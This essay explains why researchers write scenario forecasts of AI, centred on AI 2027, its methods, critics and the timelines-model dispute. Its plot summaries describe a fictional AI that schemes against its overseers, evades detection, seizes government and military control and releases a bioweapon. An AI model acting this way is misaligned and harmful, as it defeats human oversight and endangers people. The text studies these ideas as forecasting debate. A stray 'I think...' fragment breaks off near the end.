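# Why authors publish speculative AI forecasts, and what such forecasts are for

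## What a scenario forecast of AI is, and how one gets written

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one path the future could take, which its authors offer as their best guess. Several researchers have written such stories about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put online in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research, become far more capable than any person and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity.

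The authors do not expect events to match the scenario in detail. In their foreword they call the task impossible and liken it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small". Yet the team also presents the story as its best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. These positions are consistent, because a best guess can still be unlikely. Someone who has to name the exact score of a football match may answer 1–1 and give it perhaps one chance in eight, and anyone who has to name every score of a season will certainly get some wrong. This raises the question of why anyone would put so much work into such a detailed forecast.

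### Probability forecasts, scenario planning and fiction

A probability forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo put 30% on machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). When the date arrives, anyone can see whether the event has happened. But the forecast doesn't include an account of how the event would happen.

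AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability, usually give a probability for each possible year. People summarise them with either the modal year, which is the single most likely year for an event, or the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two are easy to confuse. If a forecaster thinks an event may well come soon but could take decades, the median falls later than the mode. When AI 2027 was published, for example, its team's modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong record in forecasting contests, was 2031.

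Stories can also be combined with numerical forecasts. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, written up by the organisers in March 2024, describes a workshop where each participant wrote a five-stage story running from the present to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. In groups of three, participants then considered what median date they would give for superintelligence if a colleague's story had come true up to a certain stage.

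Scenario planning, an older practice, differs in that the planner describes several futures to prepare for and does not claim that any one is the most likely. Herman Kahn developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where he wrote out ways a nuclear crisis or war might unfold so that officials would think through steps they preferred to leave vague. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener presented a "surprise-free" projection of the world along with variations on it. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business. In the early 1970s, his group gave Shell's managers several accounts of how the oil market might develop, including one in which the producing countries forced prices up sharply, as they did in late 1973. Wack wrote in 1985 that the aim had been more to change how managers pictured their world than to predict the price.

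People plan for AI in this way too. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a set of scenarios so that policy-makers can test their policies against each one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND publication, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to treat even ordinary AGI forecasts this way. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. AI 2027 uses the same Taiwan comparison to defend itself. But it also claims to describe the most likely path its writers could find, a claim that a scenario planner would leave out.

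A New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction". Kokotajlo distinguishes scenario forecasts from fiction by whether the author is trying to guess what will happen. He told Sun that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, which he thinks makes it dangerous to learn from. He had seen people divide along this line at a writing workshop. Some, like him, wrote a timeline of dated events, while others invented a character and described a day in that character's life in 2035.

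The test depends on the author's intention, which a reader can't see in the finished text, so two identical stories could get different results. But a reader can ask how the author wrote the story, and in particular whether they chose the ending first.

### The three main scenarios

Kokotajlo (2021) posted the earliest, *What 2026 looks like*, on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covers 2022 to 2026, a year at a time. Chatbots become popular but stay erratic, and excitement about them fades after peaking in 2023. The United States and China fight over computer chips. In 2025 an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious work, while automated propaganda and censorship divide the internet into hostile territories. The story stops there, with no catastrophe.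 Kokotajlo later explained in a note under the essay that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, but that he had found the takeover confusing to write and wanted to get the rest online. The essay held up well enough that people were willing to consider his sequel.

AI 2027 is that sequel, written by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean and rewritten by the blogger Scott Alexander. It covers mid-2025 to about 2030. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a stand-in for the leading American AI company, automates programming in early 2027. China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. AI progress then accelerates rapidly as AI does the research that improves AI, a process called an intelligence explosion, and leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. By then OpenBrain's AI has acquired its own goals and is working against its overseers. A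 whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

Here the story reaches a branch, where it splits into alternative continuations. In the race ending, the committee decides to continue. The AI spreads through the government and the armed forces, directs the building of a robot economy and, in 2030, releases a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* describes this ending in only moderately cheerful terms. A small committee holds power over everyone's future and happens to use it mostly well.

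The third text, AI 2040: Plan A, is a prescriptive scenario, a story of what its authors think should happen, written to support a recommendation. The team released it on 9 July 2026, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in the announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The story starts from a world much like that of AI 2027 and runs to 2040. The United States and China agree to track down nearly all advanced chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most gifted people, and set those systems to work on making AI safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who wrote parts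 of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario stipulates that America makes only good choices, while every other country has to behave believably.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

The basic procedure dates from 2021, when Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as settled, continued it into 2023, and so on. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author already has in mind, whereas real events run forwards. The AI 2027 team worked the same way, writing the period up to mid-2025 first and then each following period until it reached an ending, after which it discarded the draft and started again.

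Accounts differ on how long the project took. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he wrote most of a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, that Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and that three people worked on the project full-time. The team's own chronology puts the start of the first draft in January 2024. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the project began in the summer of 2024. Kokotajlo told Sun that the draft that became the published text dates from December 2024, and that the project took roughly five people working full-time for more than half a year. Most of these dates are consistent if some of these people count the discarded drafts as part of the project and others don't. The head counts don't quite match, since Lifland says Dean worked part-time.

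For 2025 and 2026, the authors extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The trends were little help after that, because in the scenario AI itself begins to change the speed of research. So when they got to 2027, they would stop writing and run tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act as governments, companies or AIs and respond to events in turn. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the standard version, which takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. The authors chose that moment because it is the last that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

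The games end very differently. In some the AI follows human intentions, in others it does not, and a few include a world war. The team considered turning the record of one game directly into the scenario, but took ideas from the games instead. In the foreword the authors write that about 25 exercises informed the text, while on the About page they mention both "more than a dozen" and over 30. The highest figure may include exercises that had no bearing on the text, but the authors do not say so.

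The team also sent drafts to readers in several rounds. Kokotajlo said the largest round, at the end of December 2024, drew comments from more than 100 people, including think-tank staff and congressional aides in Washington. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments. The total number of people who gave feedback is over 100 according to the foreword and hundreds according to the About page.

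The hardest decisions were about detail. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail, though he admits they never defined that rule exactly. They wrote down what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether AI would turn against its makers and how far the government would step in. On smaller questions, they made themselves pick an answer. Lifland recalls that the particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They had Vice President Vance win the 2028 election because somebody had to win it, and Kokotajlo warns against reading anything into the choice.

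A realistic scenario needs some events that are individually improbable. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing wild happens, so a story built from monthly best guesses would contain no wild events, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about even. Lifland now thinks AI 2027 has too few improbable events, but he also saw that each one added would give critics something to single out.

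Alongside the story, the team published quantitative supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of the later takeoff, AI goals and security. Most of the plot didn't come from these models. Dean finished much of the work on computing power early, and the team put those numbers straight into the story. For the AI's goals, the team listed every hypothesis it could think of and used the one it found most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland says they mainly explained reasoning already in the draft, because moving the whole plot by a year would have been a lot of work. Alexander says that when Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028, the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because it "would be annoying to change".

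The authors finished the race ending first, and they say they were not aiming at any particular outcome. For the slowdown ending, they wanted a more hopeful outcome, so they went back to the branch and asked what would most likely lead to one. This took several attempts. By Kokotajlo's test, the slowdown ending is a mixed case, because they chose the outcome in advance but made an honest guess at how it would come about. Lifland told AXRP that another reason for having two endings was that a single one might have made the team look more certain than it was.

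The last step was to improve the prose. Alexander, who had been volunteering part-time since October 2024, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The team credits him with the fun parts of the story.

### The purposes that authors state

People who write AI scenarios give several reasons for publishing them. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that writing out a concrete future can teach the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed. A definite story also lets people who disagree point to where it goes wrong, and lets everyone check years later who was right. Lifland adds that a scenario reaches a wide audience and feels more real to readers than an abstract argument does. A scenario can also recommend a course of action, as Plan A does, or test a policy through what the team calls scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible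 story in which the policy works.

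## Writing a scenario to find out what one thinks

Writing a scenario may teach the writer more than it teaches any reader. Kokotajlo gave this as his first reason at the start of *What 2026 looks like*. He also complained that most serious conversation about the future of AI stays abstract. People argue over whether economic growth will speed up or one AI project will pull ahead of the others, without describing how the world would look in any particular year if they were right.

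Kokotajlo quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted somebody to write down the size of the world economy in every year from the present to the intelligence explosion. Shlegeris couldn't do it himself. The only consistent story he knew how to write had "a ridiculously fast takeoff" (takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). Kokotajlo had to invent a great deal to get the detail he wanted, and whenever he asked himself what would really happen, it became "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He often kept details he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better and needed to move on.

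Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop that AI Impacts, a small research group, held online over two days in June 2021. He organised it with the group's Katja Grace. Participants drafted short future histories, called vignettes, and looked for weak points in each other's. A reader might ask, for instance, whether the American government would step in at a certain stage. The writer then revised the story and asked for comments again. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) says to keep revising until complaints about realism subside. The first purpose it lists is to check that abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version. It mentions theories of human extinction in particular, but also proposals for keeping AI safe, since an optimist may never have tried to write out the good outcome either.

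### One year at a time

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 20%. In principle, that number is the probability of each path the world could take times the probability of catastrophe on that path, summed over all paths. Nobody actually calculates this sum, and the researcher can get to 20% by averaging other people's estimates, or from a general feeling, without having followed a single path from start to finish.

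Kokotajlo's method is to follow one, taking each finished year as settled before writing the next. The probability of the whole story is then

P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023) × …

where each year stands for what the story has happen in it and the bar means "given". The product shrinks with every factor, which is why the finished story is so unlikely. But the writer gets the benefit from the separate factors, because each one poses a question that the overall number doesn't: if all this has happened, what do people do next?

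This matters most for knock-on effects. Someone can estimate how capable chatbots will be in 2026 by extending a trend line, but to write about 2027, they have to start from a world in which a large part of the population has spent a year talking to those chatbots. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, describes how people who skip this step forecast some narrow measure well but ignore how the thing they are forecasting will change the world.

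In writing a timeline, a person also combines beliefs they have held separately. The organisers of the 2024 *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* hoped that writers would notice when two of their own views conflicted, or when a side question mattered more than they had thought. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a list of points on which he revised his views while working on that scenario, gives a good example. He thought the best AI systems that anyone can download were a year or two behind those of the leading companies, and in the scenario the intelligence explosion also takes a year or two. So when the leading companies pass human level, the downloadable systems are only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025, and are no use as a check on a superintelligence. The conclusion fails if either estimate is very wrong, but a person could hold both beliefs for a long time without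 drawing it.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed another way to make forecasts concrete, called nearcasting. The nearcaster assumes that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what the people in charge of the AI should do. Karnofsky didn't expect events to go that way, but he thought the assumption made the problem easier to picture, and that people could repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions changed. He took seriously the objection that people reason badly about hypothetical futures. He thought repeating the exercise would provide only weak feedback, but that little other feedback was available. A nearcast needs less invention than Kokotajlo's method because the world around the AI stays fixed, but it therefore leaves out most of the knock-on effects.

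Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is closer to Kokotajlo's approach. Laine deliberately made it very specific, preferring concrete guesses to what he called "banal generalities". *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* proposes writing one or two scenarios about the coming months and years, checking after a few months what came true, and changing the method in light of the errors.

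### Three ideas and where they came from

The last part of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is about what he called chatbot class consciousness. By 2026 in his story, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots regularly, so he had to decide what they would talk about. He realised that many would ask the chatbots about their feelings, their politics and what it is like to be a chatbot. The answers would be inconsistent at first, and some would offend people, who would post screenshots. The companies would then adjust the training until the chatbots gave an approved line. Kokotajlo also guessed that users would find flat denials of feeling boring, so chatbots would end up with more interesting things to say about themselves.

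In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who said he "only thought to ask the question" once he had got to that part of the story. Companies did start with flat denials, and some have since moved away from them, but Kokotajlo calls his answer partly right and partly wrong, and thinks he put too much weight on market forces. He also missed a loop in which people post strange conversations with chatbots, the posts enter the training data, and later chatbots repeat them.

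Kokotajlo got another idea from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. If one company has started an intelligence explosion and its rivals are a couple of months behind, the rivals gain from anything that slows the leader, so they begin to call for regulation and more openness about safety. He told jasmi.news that he wouldn't have thought of this without gaming out the situation, which meant deciding what the other companies would do next. Someone estimating the overall chance of regulation could easily miss this motive, because it appears only once a company has fallen behind.

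The idea he likes best is about lie detectors. In one of the tabletop exercises for AI 2027, the players had their superhuman AIs build a reliable lie detector for humans. The American and Chinese presidents had each wanted to know how they could trust the other to keep a treaty. Now both countries could question their whole leadership every day about whether anyone under them was breaking it, so a cheat would have to keep the secret from the entire chain of command. But the president also used the machine to test officials for loyalty. Many had been pretending, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

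Jasmine Sun had asked Kokotajlo for an idea he had reached while writing and discussing AI 2027. He offered the older private scenario first and then this game, where the idea came from the players and not from writing. The team used such games for inspiration when the story reached 2027, so the writing did lead to the idea indirectly. Still, this evidence suggests that role-play deserves some of the credit Kokotajlo gives to scenario writing, because several people who are each trying to win will find uses for a machine that one author may miss.

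Alexander's list shows that such an idea can turn out to have flaws on a second look. He points out that officials could deceive their own president about the real plan and then send the president to take the test. He also considers lie detectors for AIs, which would make it much easier to tell whether an AI shares its makers' goals. But AIs would probably have invented and tested the device, so someone would have to decide whether to believe their report that it worked.

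### The writing exercise

People can try this without a research team. Kokotajlo described to Sun an exercise in which participants spend three hours writing a scenario and then an hour reading each other's. Once, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order, from fastest AI progress to slowest, so that people could walk along it and see where their own story differed from the ones next to it. Kokotajlo can't post the scenarios because participants wrote them on the understanding that they wouldn't be quoted by name outside the room. He thinks even two hours and a single page are enough to learn something.

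The closest thing to data on whether people benefit from writing a scenario is the feedback survey from the 2024 workshop. Nearly all of the 23 respondents said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland, one of the organisers, was more restrained and thought the workshop mostly worked by getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. Romeo Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours of silent writing and small-group talk. They dropped the step in which participants put probabilities on superintelligence and doom at the end of one another's scenarios, and thought the session was better without it.

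### Whether the ideas are true

The evidence so far is testimony, mostly from people who like writing scenarios and teach others to do it. The 23 respondents had chosen to attend, and people can enjoy writing a scenario and still end up with less accurate beliefs. Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Kokotajlo told Collier that people sometimes dismiss a possibility as crazy, write it out, find that every step makes sense, and rightly take it more seriously, but people who had talked themselves into a false belief would have the same experience.

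The 2021 essay includes an example of the method going wrong. In its scenario, the internet has split by 2026 into territories with separate censorship and propaganda, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have founded a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo reached this prediction the same way he reached the one about chatbots. Technology companies were already using moderation to influence debate in 2021, and he reasoned that AI would make them better at it and that people who disliked the result would leave and build their own services. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but he now thinks the prediction failed, perhaps because companies became less willing to moderate that way and some of them changed sides.

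The essay's predictions about assistants had a similar problem. Kokotajlo imagined that companies would create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but the companies used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He says rough arithmetic would have warned him against this prediction, since processing the images is very expensive and would bring in little extra money.

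He could not have known from writing these passages which ones to trust. Critics at a workshop might not have helped either. Under AI Impacts' stopping rule, an author stops revising when readers no longer object, but readers can share the author's mistake. Collier notes that in 2021 even people who were fairly sceptical of AI expected it to flood politics with misinformation.

Getting stuck is just as hard to interpret. A writer who can't make a slow takeoff coherent may have discovered that slow takeoffs are implausible, or may know too little economics to describe one. Some people also think a wide range of futures is possible and don't consider any one of them the most likely. If they write a single path, they may learn something about it, but it won't represent what they think.

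Kokotajlo describes scenarios as a complement to numerical forecasts, and this seems the right way to use them. A writer can use the story to find questions, then estimate the answers separately with base rates and some arithmetic.

A controlled test would have to compare scenario writing with other uses of the same time, because almost anyone who thinks hard about AI for several hours will come up with something. Researchers could randomly assign people of similar expertise to four groups. One would write a scenario year by year, a second would write one backwards from a given ending, a third would play a tabletop exercise, and a fourth would make numerical forecasts and discuss them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* offers a model for the fourth group. In that 2023 project, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks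 reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, so a fair comparison would need to control time more tightly.

All participants would answer the same forecasting questions before and after the exercise. Judges who didn't know which group a person had been in would rate any new considerations participants raised, and after a year or two the researchers would check whose forecasts had improved. If the scenario writers had more new ideas but no better forecasts, the method would be useful mainly for brainstorming. The group that wrote backwards would test Kokotajlo's belief that the direction of writing matters.

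### Why publish it

A scenario doesn't need to be published if its writer is the one who benefits. Kokotajlo learned from the scenario about trailing companies even though it went unpublished. Only six people from the 2024 workshop agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously, but nearly everyone who answered the survey was glad to have come.

Kokotajlo said he posted the 2021 essay unfinished because feedback would help him write the sections on 2027 and beyond, though he never finished the one on 2027. He got feedback quickly. A day after posting, he added a note that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year, with 10 million active users. Grace told him that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, since many people over 40 still rely on television, radio and print. Publication also left a dated text that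 he couldn't quietly improve, so when Collier went through it with him years later, he had to admit, for example, that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

A writer can get much of this benefit without publishing. The AI 2027 team received comments from more than 100 readers before publication, and a sealed, dated copy would have recorded what the team predicted. Writing for publication may even make it harder to explore ideas. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 is tamer than the 2021 essay, and that the team cut subplots and odd ideas because the text had several authors, limited space and more people checking it. Finding out what one thinks is a good reason to write a scenario and show it to critical readers, but it doesn't explain why the team then spent months on a website and had a well-known blogger rewrite the story for the public.

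## Giving critics something definite to answer

If one researcher says that AI could soon become dangerous and another says that society will probably adapt, they can argue for years without either having to concede, because almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit both statements. AI 2027 tries to avoid this. In its foreword, the AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are "frustratingly vague" and says that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right, provided that those who disagree also do so in public. Kokotajlo thinks so few experts write scenarios because people can check them later. He told jasmi.news that nobody can criticise you later for thoughts you never put on paper, and that he expected plenty of criticism in 2027 for whatever his team had got wrong.

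Critics of a dated story can name a step they think fails without waiting for the date. The computer scientist Wei Dai did this with the passage just before the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain catches its AI working against it and locks the memory that the AI's copies share. Dai asked why the AI lets this happen, since it helps run the company's network security and could see the discussions about catching it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, and the AI Futures Project printed his answers in a roundup of reactions. He suggested that the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. He also allowed that Dai's point might count against the slowdown ending as a whole, since in the race ending the AI does get its way through politics. Dai could not have raised this objection if Kokotajlo had only written that companies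 might notice a disloyal AI and stop.

### Finding the point of divergence

Kokotajlo thinks two scenarios are more useful than one because their writers can compare them and find the date at which they diverge. For example, both might describe the same next three years, after which one has an intelligence explosion and the other has AI gradually transforming the economy. The writers can then stop arguing about the first three years and discuss what would have to be true at that point for each outcome to follow.

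Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted a conversation in which Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed on more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about whether AIs working with a fixed stock of chips could improve their own research so much that, for example, ten years of progress took six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated some time in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he expected AIs that could beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed.

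Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore know what to watch for, but the outcome will only partly settle their disagreement. Suppose Erdil gives the explosion a 15% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have assigned about three times as much probability to the actual outcome as Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have assigned 85% to Kokotajlo's 50%, an advantage of only 1.7 to 1. A reasonable onlooker could still side with either of them afterwards. They also found this disagreement by talking, so people may not need two written scenarios to find one, although writing them would probably have revealed more differences.

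### Bets, bounties and a contest

On its website, the AI Futures Project promised $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast so much that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and named three older texts that would meet the standard: *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, *AI and Leviathan* and Laine's history of the future. Anyone who disagreed about a forecast could also propose a bet.

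Within a few weeks the team had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. A panel that may include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs of the day will judge that bet in April 2028. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so he needs to be about 89% sure to expect a profit. Even these terms were described in the team's blog post as "basically giving money away to Jan".

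Many other people offered bets, but most depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team didn't want to keep making the same bet, so it asked for conditional bets of the form "if there is an explosion, then X". This exposes a weakness in the case for detail. AI 2027 contains hundreds of definite statements, but a large share describe a world after the explosion. If the explosion doesn't happen, nobody will learn whether the authors were right about the robot economy or the treaty with China.

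The contest did worse. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people entered and that most entries were of very low quality. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. Others skipped long periods or left important questions open. Kokotajlo admitted that plausibility is a matter of judgement, and the judges had written the scenario that entrants were supposed to challenge. Someone who finds AI 2027 implausible might have ranked the entries differently. More than a year later, Lifland told AXRP that he was still disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario, given how much attention it got.

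David Abecassis, who had given the team ideas early on, wrote an alternative branch. A writer called Yitzi published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team replied that this could well happen, and that such shocks, each too unlikely on its own to include in the story, partly explained why its median dates were later than its modal ones. The team also planned two more branches, and the *AI Futures Project* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers mentoring to people who want to write others.

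### The argument over the timelines model

The most thorough criticism came from titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist who had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. But the scenario kept spreading, so in June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It covers only one of the scenario's supplements, the forecast of when a company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

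The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives programming tasks to people and to AIs, and records how long the people take. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 the best figure was about 15 minutes, and the forecasting team estimated that it was doubling every four and a half months. The team then asked when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

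The dispute was mostly about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to an exponential, where every doubling takes the same time, and 45% to a faster curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

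So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Peter Johnson, another critic, tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how this changes the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and ignoring any help AI gives to research.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
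|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Cutting the starting AI's time horizon by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays the forecast arrival by only about eight months. This looks absurd, but *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, gives a reasonable answer. The theory is that doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, so a 15-nanosecond AI would be at a much earlier and slower part of the curve. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time.

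That answer doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter, and this number largely determines the date. With 5% the horizon becomes infinite after seven and a half years, and with 20% after less than two. The published model treated the 10% as certain. titotal also showed that the data could help little, by fitting two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one became infinite by 2030, when the other had reached a horizon of only a few months.

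The team's case for the faster curve was mainly conceptual. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. The team also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new learning than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

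A second problem was a bug. In the model, AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code multiplied these numbers and took the square root, which gives 3.06. titotal ran the calculation backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down then. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the gain over having no AI. The gains are 0.1 and 7.5, so the halfway gain is 0.87 and the multiplier is 1.87. With the correct formula, AI speeds up research much less along the way, and the median date for a superhuman coder is nine months later.

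titotal's most embarrassing finding was about a graph on the AI 2027 website, in which a rising curve ran through METR's data and on towards 2027. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, though the model used 10%, and the curve hadn't come from the model at all. Meanwhile Kokotajlo and Alexander had been plotting new AI systems against it and reporting that the results seemed to fit their prediction. Lifland explained that the curve was a simplified illustration, which he had meant to replace before the deadline. Much later the team discovered that it had also drawn the illustration wrongly. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, when it should have done this for each doubling of the horizon itself. The wrong curve was too high in 2025 and ended up in about the right place in early 2027.

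The team apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the new systems would have looked even more impressive next to the model's central path. The team was right about the direction of the error, but readers who thought a forecast was passing a test were comparing the data with a line that nobody had forecast.

The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It dropped one of its arguments for the faster curve, corrected the graph and the description of the model, and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Fixing everything the two critics had found, and a few smaller problems the team noticed itself, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

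The new model of December 2025 also left out a section based on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. titotal had pointed out that the team fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores and then entered its own estimates, which differed from the fit. titotal had at first accused the team of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then found them and apologised. But on the main question, the team moved further from titotal's view. Lifland now gives the faster curve a probability of about 90%, up from 45%, though with a typical shortening of 8%. The new model still gave later dates overall.

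titotal and Lifland never agreed on whether the exercise was worth doing. titotal had seen people base life decisions on what he called "shoddy toy models", and declined to offer a rival one because it would also be shaky. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for benefits spread over a career, so ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical points but finds him much too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

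I think... 

### Critics who reject the premises

Some critics think the trouble starts long before any particular line of code.

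## Drawing public and political attention

Most of the people who argued over doubling times already followed AI, but the AI Futures Project also wanted to reach people who didn't. Kokotajlo's case for trying starts from what he calls a "crazy open secret". He told jasmi.news that many people at the AI companies expect something more or less like AI 2027 but are too busy building it to write about it. He also thinks dozens of people could have written his 2021 essay just as accurately, because it mostly put into words what specialists already thought. Jasmine Sun agreed from a journalist's perspective, saying that reporters and officials learn about AI from whoever publishes something readable or takes their calls, so the public's picture of AI depends heavily on who has time to talk.

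Outsiders can't easily check what insiders privately expect, but some insiders have made their predictions public. The foreword to AI 2027 notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. However, a date alone gives readers very little help in picturing what might happen.

### One sample from many futures

Some defenders of AI 2027 use a statistical argument to justify telling a story. They describe a forecaster's view of the future as a probability distribution over a huge number of possible histories, which depends on uncertain, interacting quantities such as how much AI speeds up research and how governments react. Few listeners can do much with a list of such quantities, so the forecaster draws one history from the distribution and writes it up. The details make that history concrete, and readers don't have to believe each one. People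 who try to explain AI risk to friends report that the friends nearly always ask for a story of how it would happen.

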